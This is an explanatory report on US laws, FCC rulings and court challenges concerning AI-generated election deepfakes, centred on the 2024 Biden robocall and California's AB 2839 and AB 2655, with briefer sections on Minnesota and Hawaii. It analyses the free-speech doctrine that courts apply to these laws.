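# Laws and rulings against AI election deepfakes, and the free-speech challenges to them

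## The Biden robocall, the FCC's ruling on AI voices, and the free-speech tests

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that software has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Since 2024, governments have tried several ways to keep deepfakes from deceiving voters. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, ruled that an old law on automated calls covers AI voices. California and other states passed new laws against deceptive election media. The European Union issued election guidelines for the largest online platforms. The American measures must comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and courts have already struck some of them down.

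### The New Hampshire calls

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The message dismissed Republican efforts to draw Democrats into the Republican primary as "a bunch of malarkey", a pet phrase of Biden's, and then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in a primary does not affect a person's right to vote in the general election.

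The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes the operation in detail, using emails, payment records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the veteran political consultant responsible. Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) identifies the acquaintance as a magician. He used ElevenLabs voice software to make two versions of the recording, which he sent back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

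Kramer had meanwhile hired a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting. He gave it a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a Biden write-in campaign. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the firm had placed 9,581 calls. The former chair, who knew nothing of the scheme, was by then getting calls from puzzled strangers, and spent that night and the next day trying to correct the message.

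Kramer admitted his part in late February, after the magician had gone to the press. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but said he had acted without the campaign's knowledge. He said he wanted to provoke regulation, and compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws.

### What the FCC ruled

On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC released a declaratory ruling, which is a formal statement of how existing law applies rather than a new rule. The agency had suggested the same reading of the law in November 2023, and no commenter had opposed it, although the timing made the ruling look like a response to the New Hampshire calls.

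The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but Congress defined neither adjective. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) reasons that an AI-generated voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, whether the software clones a real person's voice or invents one. Callers also cannot avoid the restrictions by arguing that a conversational AI system is equivalent to a live agent. The FCC had held in 2020 that a call was still "prerecorded" when a human operator chose which clips to play, and it extended that logic to AI. If the AI system plays recorded messages, the call is also "prerecorded".

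The caller's main duty is to get prior express consent from the person called, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. The consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising or telemarketing. The message must also begin by clearly stating who is responsible for it, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

A political campaign needs a voter's consent before it calls their mobile phone with an AI voice. The FCC has exempted noncommercial calls to home landlines from this rule since 1992. *Political AI robocalls without consent* (The Dispute Index, 2026) lists the conditions: at most three calls from the same caller to a line in any 30 days, an automated opt-out, and a do-not-call list kept by the caller. Within those limits, a campaign that identifies itself may send AI-voiced messages to landlines without consent. The rule on artificial voices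 does not apply to a live volunteer who reads out a false script.

The FCC did not make AI robocalls illegal, although people often say it did. The agency is to blame for the confusion, because it headlined its press release "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal" (FCC, 2024). A day later, the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that the ruling only puts AI voices under the same rules as other artificial and prerecorded voices, which callers may use if they comply.

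Fines for breaking those rules can exceed $23,000 a call, according to an FCC figure reported by Fortune (2024). People who receive unlawful calls can also sue for $500 a call (or their actual loss, if greater), and a court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 a call if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. Damages for 10,000 unlawful calls would be $5 million, or up to $15 million if all were wilful. These totals are closer to ceilings than forecasts, because the money is owed to each recipient separately and adds up only if they sue together, usually in a class action.

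The ruling has since lost some of its force in private suits. Many federal trial courts used to treat the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding, because another statute, the Hobbs Act, reserves challenges to the agency's orders for the appeals courts. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over junk faxes, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a trial court hearing an enforcement suit must respect the agency's view but decide for itself what the statute means. Defendants can now argue in each new case that the statute's word "artificial" does not cover a convincing voice clone.

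That argument does not look strong. In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), before the FCC ruled, the federal appeals court for the western states had described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence." Mass political calls like the New Hampshire one also play a recording, so the word "prerecorded" covers them whatever "artificial" means. The ruling is most open to challenge on AI systems that compose their side of a conversation live, which is also where it adds the most to existing law.

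### Who answered for the calls

None of the official penalties for the New Hampshire calls rested on the February ruling. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending false caller-ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer broke that law by displaying someone else's number. The FCC said that such a violation does not depend on the content of the call, but it treated the fake Biden voice and the false advice about "saving" a vote as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive. It did not have to show that any voter stayed at home. The fine started at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls that staff had verified, and the commissioners doubled the total because of the gravity of the conduct. Kramer never answered the charges.

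The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty under its caller ID authentication rules for Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the telephone network. As the law firm Cooley explained in *FCC proposes big fines for robocall violations* (2024), Lingo had labelled the calls as legitimate although the number was spoofed. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and promised to check its customers more carefully.

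New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under state election law for felony voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. The Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot* put the number of charges at 26. Kramer admitted the important facts about how he carried out the robocall, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every count that reached trial. His lawyers argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the New Hampshire primary, which made it a straw poll. They also argued that he had impersonated no candidate, because Biden had not put his name on the ballot.

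The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting group, and several voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the companies in federal court in March 2024. They sued under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, and state law. They asked for damages and an injunction, which is a court order forbidding the conduct or, when the defendant is a government, the enforcement of a law. An injunction may be preliminary, lasting while the case runs, or permanent, issued after judgment.

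Even the TCPA claim did not need the FCC's ruling, since Kramer's message was a recording, which the Act already covered. The FCC had already used the Act to fine two hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, about $5.1 million for robocalls that did not involve AI. Their 2020 calls to majority-Black areas falsely warned that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection.

### Federal proposals since 2024

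In August 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed further rules specifically for AI calls. They would define an "AI-generated call" and require callers to disclose the use of AI both when they ask for consent and at the start of the call. RCR Wireless reported that the three Democratic commissioners and Brendan Carr, a Republican, approved the proposal, while the other Republican, Nathan Simington, backed it in part.

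That summer, FCC commissioners split over a separate proposal to require radio and television stations to ask whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, to announce it on air. The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) described the proposal as still pending that autumn. The FCC had not adopted it when Carr, who had dissented, became chairman in January 2025.

In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, closed a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen to ban deliberately deceptive deepfakes of political opponents, without writing a rule. Its chairman, Sean Cooksey, held that such a rule would exceed the agency's limited authority and that Congress should act first. The commissioners instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on candidates fraudulently pretending to speak for an opponent applies whatever technology they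 use.

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to loosen the consent rule so that any caller could make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones with an artificial voice, "including an AI-generated voice", without consent. It offered to accept the conditions that apply to landline calls. The FCC invited comments four days later in its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), with the last replies due on 19 October, fifteen days before the midterm elections.

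The group argued on free-speech grounds. Its president, David McIntosh, asked the FCC to treat political speech as it already treats calls about parcels and bank accounts, ABC News reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The group also said that AI would let campaigns reach voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but that one major deterrent to callers would be gone.

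The FCC showed little interest in it. A spokesperson called the request for comments routine, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). Six days before the election, Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) quoted the agency as telling Reuters that it had "zero plans" to act.

### The free-speech tests

The TCPA has survived for more than thirty years partly because it regulates a way of reaching people, not what they are told. Its basic rule is the same whether a call uses a cloned voice to lie about an election or to read a weather forecast. To apply a law against election deepfakes, however, someone has to judge who appears in the message, whether it concerns an election and whether it would fool people.

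American courts call such a measure content-based because it applies to speech based on its subject or message. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which few survive because they must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law faces a milder test. It must serve an important government interest, fit that interest reasonably closely, and leave speakers other ways to reach their audience.

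The robocall ban has already faced a similar challenge. In 2015 Congress exempted calls that collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political consultants who wanted to call mobile phones sued, and in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) the Supreme Court agreed that the law now favoured one subject over others, since a robocaller could ask for repayment of a government loan but not for a campaign donation. Six justices found the exemption unconstitutional, but seven chose to strike it out and leave the ban standing, so the consultants gained nothing. Club for Growth's complaint about parcels and bank accounts is similar and carries the same risk, because a court that found the favouritism unlawful could end the favoured treatment. An exemption for political calls alone would also single out a subject.

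In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), a federal appeals court struck down a South Carolina law that restricted commercial and political robocalls but no others. The court found the law content-based and reasoned that the state could have protected residents' privacy with less selective measures, such as time-of-day limits or do-not-call lists.

Some content-based laws are also viewpoint-based, meaning that they favour one side. For example, a law might punish only fakes that harm a candidate and permit fakes that flatter one. Judges treat viewpoint-based laws as the most suspect kind of speech regulation. Anyone drafting a deepfake law could easily write one by accident, because legislators worry about the harmful fakes.

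The First Amendment can protect even a lie, as the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a federal statute. Six justices voted to strike down the statute. Four of them said that falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment, and that the government should have relied on rebuttal, for instance by publishing a database of real medal winners. The other two applied a less strict test. They also observed that political lies can change behaviour, for instance by winning votes, but that prosecuting them is especially dangerous because officials may choose which ones to pursue.

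*Alvarez* allows laws against lies that do specific kinds of damage, such as fraud, defamation, perjury and impersonating an official. States can probably ban lies about how voting works too. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court remarked that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Kramer's call comes close to this kind of message, and may qualify as one, because it implied that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November. A fake clip of a candidate insulting veterans fits much less well because it misleads voters about the candidate rather than about voting procedures.

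Both sides can use the New Hampshire robocall to argue about whether rebuttal is enough. Counterspeech came quickly: reporters were covering the story by Monday morning, a day before the vote, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake. But the calls had gone to individual phones, and a correction on the news might not reach everyone who heard them. Supporters of regulation, including California's lawyers, cite the robocall as proof that the harm is real. Opponents can reply that existing law already covered it.

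Many legislatures have chosen to require labels rather than ban deepfakes. These disclaimers, which state that AI or other digital tools made or altered a piece of media, leave the speech in circulation, but they are compelled speech, meaning words that the law forces a speaker to add. Courts accept some compelled speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld required notices of who paid for a political ad, and the TCPA similarly requires callers to identify themselves. A label saying that the content is fake is a heavier burden because it changes how the audience takes the message and can ruin a joke.

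The form of a lawsuit matters as much as the test. In an as-applied challenge, a speaker contests only the law's use against that speaker, and Kramer would have had a weak case. In a facial challenge, the challenger argues that the law is invalid as written. In free-speech cases, this requires showing that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, a requirement the Supreme Court stressed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A deepfake law could therefore be valid as applied to Kramer and still be struck down on its face because it also restricts satirists.

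Satirists can also challenge a law before they are prosecuted under it. To have standing to sue, they must show a real injury, but a credible threat of enforcement is enough. The Supreme Court said so in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), which concerned an Ohio ban on false statements about candidates. That ruling let the case go ahead, and a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2016.

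## California's two laws and Kohls v. Bonta

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 was aimed at people who post deceptive election media, and AB 2655 at the platforms that carry it. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", challenged AB 2839 on the day it took effect, suing California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and secretary of state, Shirley Weber. The court later combined *Kohls v. Bonta* with three other suits, whose plaintiffs included The Babylon Bee, a satirical website; Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who shares its posts; and Rumble, a video platform.

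Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against both laws in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal provision that bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The legislature has since rewritten AB 2839, and California has appealed the ruling on AB 2655.

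### What AB 2839 prohibited

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) restricted "materially deceptive content". It defined this as audio or visual media that someone intentionally made or altered digitally so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Brightening a picture or removing background noise did not count.

The ban covered political ads and almost any other public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or vote counting. A fake of a candidate broke the law if it was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". A fake of an elections official, voting machine, ballot or polling place broke the law if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. For a fake of an elected official talking about an election, either kind of harm was enough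 to break the law.

The ban applied only if the distributor acted knowingly and with "malice", which here meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. It ran for 120 days before any election in California. For fakes of elections officials and equipment, it continued for 60 days after the election.

AB 2839 relied on civil suits. Candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and anyone who had seen or heard the fake (a "recipient") could sue for an injunction or damages. They could sue even someone who had only reposted it, but they needed clear and convincing evidence.

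News organisations could show a fake if they made clear that it was one. Online services were not liable for their users' posts. Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer. Satire needed a disclaimer too: "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. An audio clip had to include a spoken disclaimer at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes.

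### The Harris video

On 26 July 2024 Kohls had posted a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", in which an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in an ad like this "should be illegal". Legislators had introduced AB 2655 in February, so the video did not inspire it, but the plaintiffs say legislators rushed the bill through because of the video.

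If AB 2839 had been in force that July, the video would have met most of its conditions. Software had produced the voice, Harris had not said the words, and she was running for president on California's ballot. The election was less than 120 days away. Kohls knew the words were false, which satisfied the law's definition of malice, and an ad in which a candidate seems to admit she is incompetent could plausibly cost her votes.

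It is unclear whether the video met the law's condition that a reasonable person would take it for authentic. Candidates do not usually insult themselves in their own ads, and Kohls's title showed that the video was a joke, but people who saw Musk's post had no such warning. California's lawyers told the court in 2024 that a voter could have concluded the video was real. In 2025 they argued that the law did not generally cover parody. At the hearing that August, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

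### The preliminary injunction

Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, about a month before the presidential election. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and found that it was content-based and would probably fail strict scrutiny.

He worried that almost any altered content could count as harmful, and suggested that AI-generated estimates of voter turnout might break the law. That is unlikely, because the ban covered only false portrayals of particular people and election equipment. He had a more concrete objection to the satire disclaimer, which at the required size would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video.

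Mendez wrote in the order that a narrow enough labelling rule might survive, and he left in force the requirement for a spoken disclaimer on audio clips.

### California's defence

California made its full case in March 2025, in the Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025). Its lawyers argued that Mendez had misjudged what the law covered. They said a clip with Donald Trump's face on Superman's body would be legal without a disclaimer because no reasonable person would believe he is Superman, and a *Saturday Night Live* sketch would be legal for the same reason. Defamation law uses a similar test, under which satire is not defamatory if a reasonable reader would not take it as fact, even if a few people do.

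A satirist who was unsure could add the disclaimer and be safe. The state argued that this would not spoil the work, because parody usually depends on the audience recognising it as parody. The notice had to be on the video itself because titles get lost when people share videos, as happened with Musk's post.

The state's lawyers also asked Mendez to weigh the law's legitimate uses against its effect on satirists, as the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision requires in a facial challenge. AB 2839 would apply to fakes made by foreign governments, to calls like the Biden robocall, and to a candidate who fakes a video of an opponent to win votes. The lawyers compared that last case to fraud, in which someone lies for material gain.

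California's expert witness argued against relying on rebuttal because political deepfakes can spread faster than corrections, and some circulate in encrypted chats and private groups that officials cannot see. The witness also described deepfakes as "sticky", meaning that they keep influencing people who know they are fake. The state concluded that the only effective remedy was to stop their distribution. It added that defamation suits do little about a fake that damages confidence in the vote count rather than a candidate's reputation.

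This evidence complicated the state's defence of the disclaimer, because if people remain influenced by a video they know is fake, a notice on it may not protect them. California could reply that a notice people see from the start works differently from a later correction, but it also said in its motion that labelling could not undo the harm of seeing a deepfake.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the state. It compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and using someone's likeness without permission. But it conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", and Mendez quoted this in his ruling against the state.

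### The 2025 judgment

Mendez's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), issued on 29 August, starts by finding that AB 2839 was content-based, because the law singled out media about candidates, officials and voting. It also finds the law viewpoint-based, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate or undermined confidence in a result but not those that did the opposite.

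The law's text let California argue that harm to "a candidate" included harm to a rival, since a flattering fake of one candidate can hurt another. But the state's own motion described the law as protecting the candidate shown in the fake.

Mendez also found that the law favoured some speakers. Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters could air fakes on similar terms, but an ordinary person who posted a non-satirical fake had no such option.

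Both sides agreed that the ban faced strict scrutiny unless it covered only unprotected speech, such as defamation or fraud. Mendez held that it went well beyond both. AB 2839 punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, and it counted harm to "electoral prospects" as well as reputation. Fraud requires that someone relies on a lie and is harmed as a result, but AB 2839 had no such requirement. It also let almost anyone sue, whereas a defamation suit must come from the person whose reputation was harmed, and this invited malicious cases.

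California did persuade Mendez that its interest was compelling. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, relying on the state's expert and on the Biden robocall. He described such fakes as having "deceived voters", while the state had said in its motion only that they "could have".

The law failed because Mendez thought California had less restrictive options. He suggested several:

- It could punish false speech that actually causes interference with voters, coercion or intimidation.
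- It could ban demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting.
- It could let only candidates whom the false speech had actually harmed sue.
- It could pay for public education about AI, or set up committees to counter deceptive content.

On rebuttal, the plaintiffs' expert described Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, and Grok, X's chatbot, as "scalable solutions" already in use. This did not really answer California's expert, because a correction can reach millions of people and still fail to change their minds. But California had the burden of proof, and Mendez found that it had produced no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

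Mendez also rejected the state's request to weigh the law's valid uses against its invalid ones. He held that valid uses cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint, and that the invalid uses would regularly outweigh the valid ones anyway.

He then concluded that the law covered some of the plaintiffs' own videos because ordinary people had mistaken them for real. This is one of the weaker steps in the judgment, since the statute's test was what a reasonable person would think, not whether anyone had been fooled. California could not easily object, having said earlier that a voter could have believed the Harris video.

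Mendez treated the satire disclaimer as compelled speech. California asked for the milder test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures, but he applied strict scrutiny. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also cited an appeals court ruling that a health warning filling 20% of an advertisement was too burdensome.

Mendez also found the law too vague. For example, a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the campaign. The state's lawyer could not or would not say whether the Harris video, the best-known example, was legal, which strengthened the case that the law was vague.

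Finally, the judge struck down the entire law. This included the spoken disclaimer requirement he had spared in 2024, because it applied specifically to candidates who posted fakes of themselves. California offered to drop the type-size rule for satire, but satire would still have needed a disclaimer while more harmful fakes needed none.

The final injunction is much narrower than this reasoning. The 2024 order had stopped the state from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839, but the final injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. Mendez did not explain the change. The final injunction also binds only Bonta, Weber and people acting with them, although AB 2839 let private citizens sue. It would not protect another satirist, who could still cite the judgment in court.

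### The 2026 rewrite

On 19 September 2026 Newsom signed AB 502, which amends AB 2839 and took effect immediately, in time for the midterm elections on 3 November. The Assembly had passed an early version 75 to 0 and the final one 61 to 17, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026). The enrolled text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), responds to many of Mendez's objections.

| | AB 2839 in 2024 | After AB 502 |
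|---|---|---|
| Test for a fake of a candidate | Likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects | Material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election |
| Period for candidates | 120 days before any California election | 30 days before an election in which the candidate is running |
| Period for elections officials and equipment | 120 days before to 60 days after | 30 days before to 38 days after |
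| Who may sue | Anyone who saw or heard it, candidates, committees, elections officials | The person depicted, candidates, committees, elections officials |
| Satire | Needs a disclaimer | Exempt if a reasonable person would recognise it, or if it has a disclaimer |
| Size of a video disclaimer | At least as large as the largest other text | At least 4% of the screen's height or width, whichever is less |

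The new test covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, which should help against the charge of viewpoint discrimination. But the law is still content-based and bans most serious fakes outright. Mendez's vagueness objection may also still apply, because people must now guess whether a fake would matter to voters. Any candidate or committee in the election can sue, which is broader than Mendez's suggestion to let only harmed candidates sue.

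No one appears to have sued over the amended law yet. It is unclear whether the 2025 injunction, which names AB 2839, protects the three plaintiffs from the amended version.

Newsom signed a second bill that day to keep an older California deepfake law in force until 2031. That law forbids people from distributing a deceptive fake of a candidate if they act with actual malice and intend to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026) explains that the law allows such a fake if it carries a disclaimer.

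### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 applied to websites, apps and search engines with at least a million users in California. Their duties began when someone reported a fake, so they did not have to search for every one. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents several of the plaintiffs, describes these duties in detail in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

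Platforms had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive content and to respond to each report within 36 hours. They had to remove content that met the law's conditions within 72 hours of the report, then find and remove close copies. The conditions, which resembled AB 2839's, were that the content harmed a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or falsely undermined confidence in an election result, and that the platform knew the content qualified or recklessly ignored that fact. The removal requirement applied from 120 days before an election through election day, and for another 60 days for fakes of elections officials.

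Other reported fakes needed a disclaimer that the content "has been manipulated and is not authentic". This requirement began six months before an election and covered fakes posted too early for removal, as well as some ads and election messages that the removal rule did not cover. The law exempted satire but did not define it.

Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to order compliance. The legislature knew that Section 230 might be an obstacle. The first version of the bill included a sentence disclaiming any effect on Section 230, but legislators removed it within weeks. A Senate committee later predicted a challenge.

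Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, so he never decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) followed on 20 August. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an interactive computer service, so other platforms benefit too.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025 (No. 25-6138). The two sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026. The central dispute is whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the same court held that deciding whether to remove a user's post is part of publishing, so Section 230 blocks suits over a failure to remove one. But it let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken its own promise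 to take down fake profiles.

To win, California has to show that AB 2655's duties, like Yahoo's promise, do not depend on the platform's role as a publisher. That looks difficult for the removal rule, which deals almost entirely with that role. The reporting channel is easier to defend, because a platform could provide one without taking anything down. The plaintiffs say that another part of Section 230 protects services from liability over tools for blocking content. That part protects a service for offering such tools, but less clearly for refusing to offer them.

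The policy argument for AB 2655 follows from the state's evidence in the AB 2839 case. If corrections arrive too late, a platform may be the only party able to stop a fake before millions of people see it.

The plaintiffs answer that platforms cannot make these judgments reliably. Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of video a day and says it knows of no software that can identify materially deceptive content, so staff would have to check what hundreds of candidates had really said. The American Civil Liberties Union warned legislators that platforms would remove lawful posts out of caution. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, filed a brief supporting the argument that Section 230 overrides the removal and labelling rules.

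Public reports showed no Ninth Circuit decision by early December 2026. The questions before the court concern only AB 2655, and it is unclear whether California separately appealed the AB 2839 judgment. If California wins on Section 230, it will still have to defeat the plaintiffs' free-speech claims, which they raised in the appeal as a separate reason to block the law.

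## Other state laws in court, and whether campaigns comply

California is one of 31 states with a law on election deepfakes, according to MultiState's July 2026 survey, *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Six months earlier, Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28. These laws have drawn support from both parties in every state that has passed one, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. Congress has not passed an equivalent. In *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, Public Citizen accuses the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress of trying to override state AI laws without replacing them with meaningful federal rules.

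### What the statutes require

By MultiState's count, Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive election deepfakes even if they carry a disclaimer. Most other states allow them with one. Some disclaimer laws are bans with an exception for labelled media, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Researchers also classify the laws differently. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) counts only two outright bans, in Minnesota and Texas, among the 26 state laws enacted by the end of 2025, and groups Oregon with the disclaimer states.

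Eleven of those 26 laws apply for 90 days before an election or, in Minnesota, before a nominating convention. Ten have no time limit. The other five apply for periods ranging from 30 days in Texas to about nine months in Hawaii.

At least nine of the 26 states impose criminal penalties. In Texas an offender faces up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, and in Mississippi up to five years and $10,000. Other states rely on civil fines or on lawsuits by candidates. Colorado's civil penalty is at least 10% of what the offender paid to advertise the deepfake.

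Gueorguieva and colleagues read at least 16 of the laws as explicitly covering only deceptive uses of AI, and at least nine as covering other uses too. Wisconsin's, for example, covers AI content in any communication meant to influence an election, deceptive or not. California's AB 2355, which exists alongside AB 2839, is also one of these broader laws. It requires political committees to label AI ads with the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," as WashU Law's *Political Media* notes.

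The laws also differ on what the distributor must have known. Some states require proof of intent to deceive, while others punish people who should have realised the content was fake. Most states exempt news organisations and platforms, and many exempt satire.

### Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 law bans circulating an unauthorised deepfake of a candidate with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second up to five years and $10,000. The law has survived challenges so far because no court has ruled on whether it violates the First Amendment.

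Christopher Kohls, the satirist behind the Harris video, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, over the state's election deepfake law in September 2024. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused them a preliminary injunction in *Kohls v. Ellison*. She found that Kohls lacked standing because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he labels his videos as parody. Franson had waited more than a year after the law took effect before suing, which undercut her claim that she needed urgent protection.

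The state had filed a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes that cited two academic articles that do not exist. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, wrote the declaration. He admitted that he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting it and had not noticed the invented citations. Provinzino refused to consider the declaration, but the state did not need it because it won on standing and delay.

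Kohls's parody label therefore hurt his case in Minnesota. In California, Judge Mendez had found that the state's law covered some of the plaintiffs' videos because ordinary people had taken them for real. Both states' laws used a reasonable-person test, so the results differed more because of how the judges interpreted the videos than because of how the statutes were worded.

X Corp., which runs the social network X, brought a separate challenge in 2025. In September 2026 Ellison urged a federal judge to dismiss its amended complaint, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled. If Ellison wins, the law will stay in force without the judge deciding whether it is constitutional.

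### Hawaii

Hawaii also argued that its challengers lacked standing, but it lost on that point and then on the merits. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's Act 191 in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled on 30 January, three days before the act's restrictions were due to resume for the midterm campaign.

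The 2024 act made it a crime to distribute a realistic deepfake about a candidate or ballot question "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people voted. The act allowed labelled fakes, but its rules on the size and duration of video labels were as strict as AB 2839's. Anyone who altered existing media also had to cite the original.

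The plaintiffs in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* were The Babylon Bee, which had also sued California, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics to about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to share unlabeled AI images of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green, and of Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled".

The state's lawyers said the act did not cover satire because no reasonable viewer would believe it. Park replied that people had mistaken The Bee's articles for real news and that the act had no exception for satire. The state had also never promised not to enforce the act against the plaintiffs, and even with such a promise, candidates and groups representing voters could still have sued them. To establish standing, the plaintiffs only had to show that the act arguably covered their posts.

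On the merits, the state conceded that the act regulated speech by subject. Unlike AB 2839, the act was not viewpoint-based as written, because it covered fakes that changed votes in either direction. But Park thought it would probably favour one side in practice, since candidates would not sue over a fake that helped them. California's 2026 rewrite of AB 2839 could face the same objection, because it too relies on lawsuits by candidates and others with a stake in the race.

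Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, although nothing in the record showed that legislators had considered a real case of a deepfake harming one. She then found that the state had not used the least restrictive means:

- **Existing law.** The plaintiffs pointed out that Hawaii already bans knowingly false statements about when, where and how to vote. The state said in its own motion that "much of what Act 191 restricts" would also be defamation, which suggested that it needed the act less.
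- **Education.** The state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, but said it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not restrict speech to save money.
- **Rebuttal.** The state's expert made much the same case against relying on corrections as California's had. The plaintiffs' expert replied that it applied equally to written misinformation, and cited research showing that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread.

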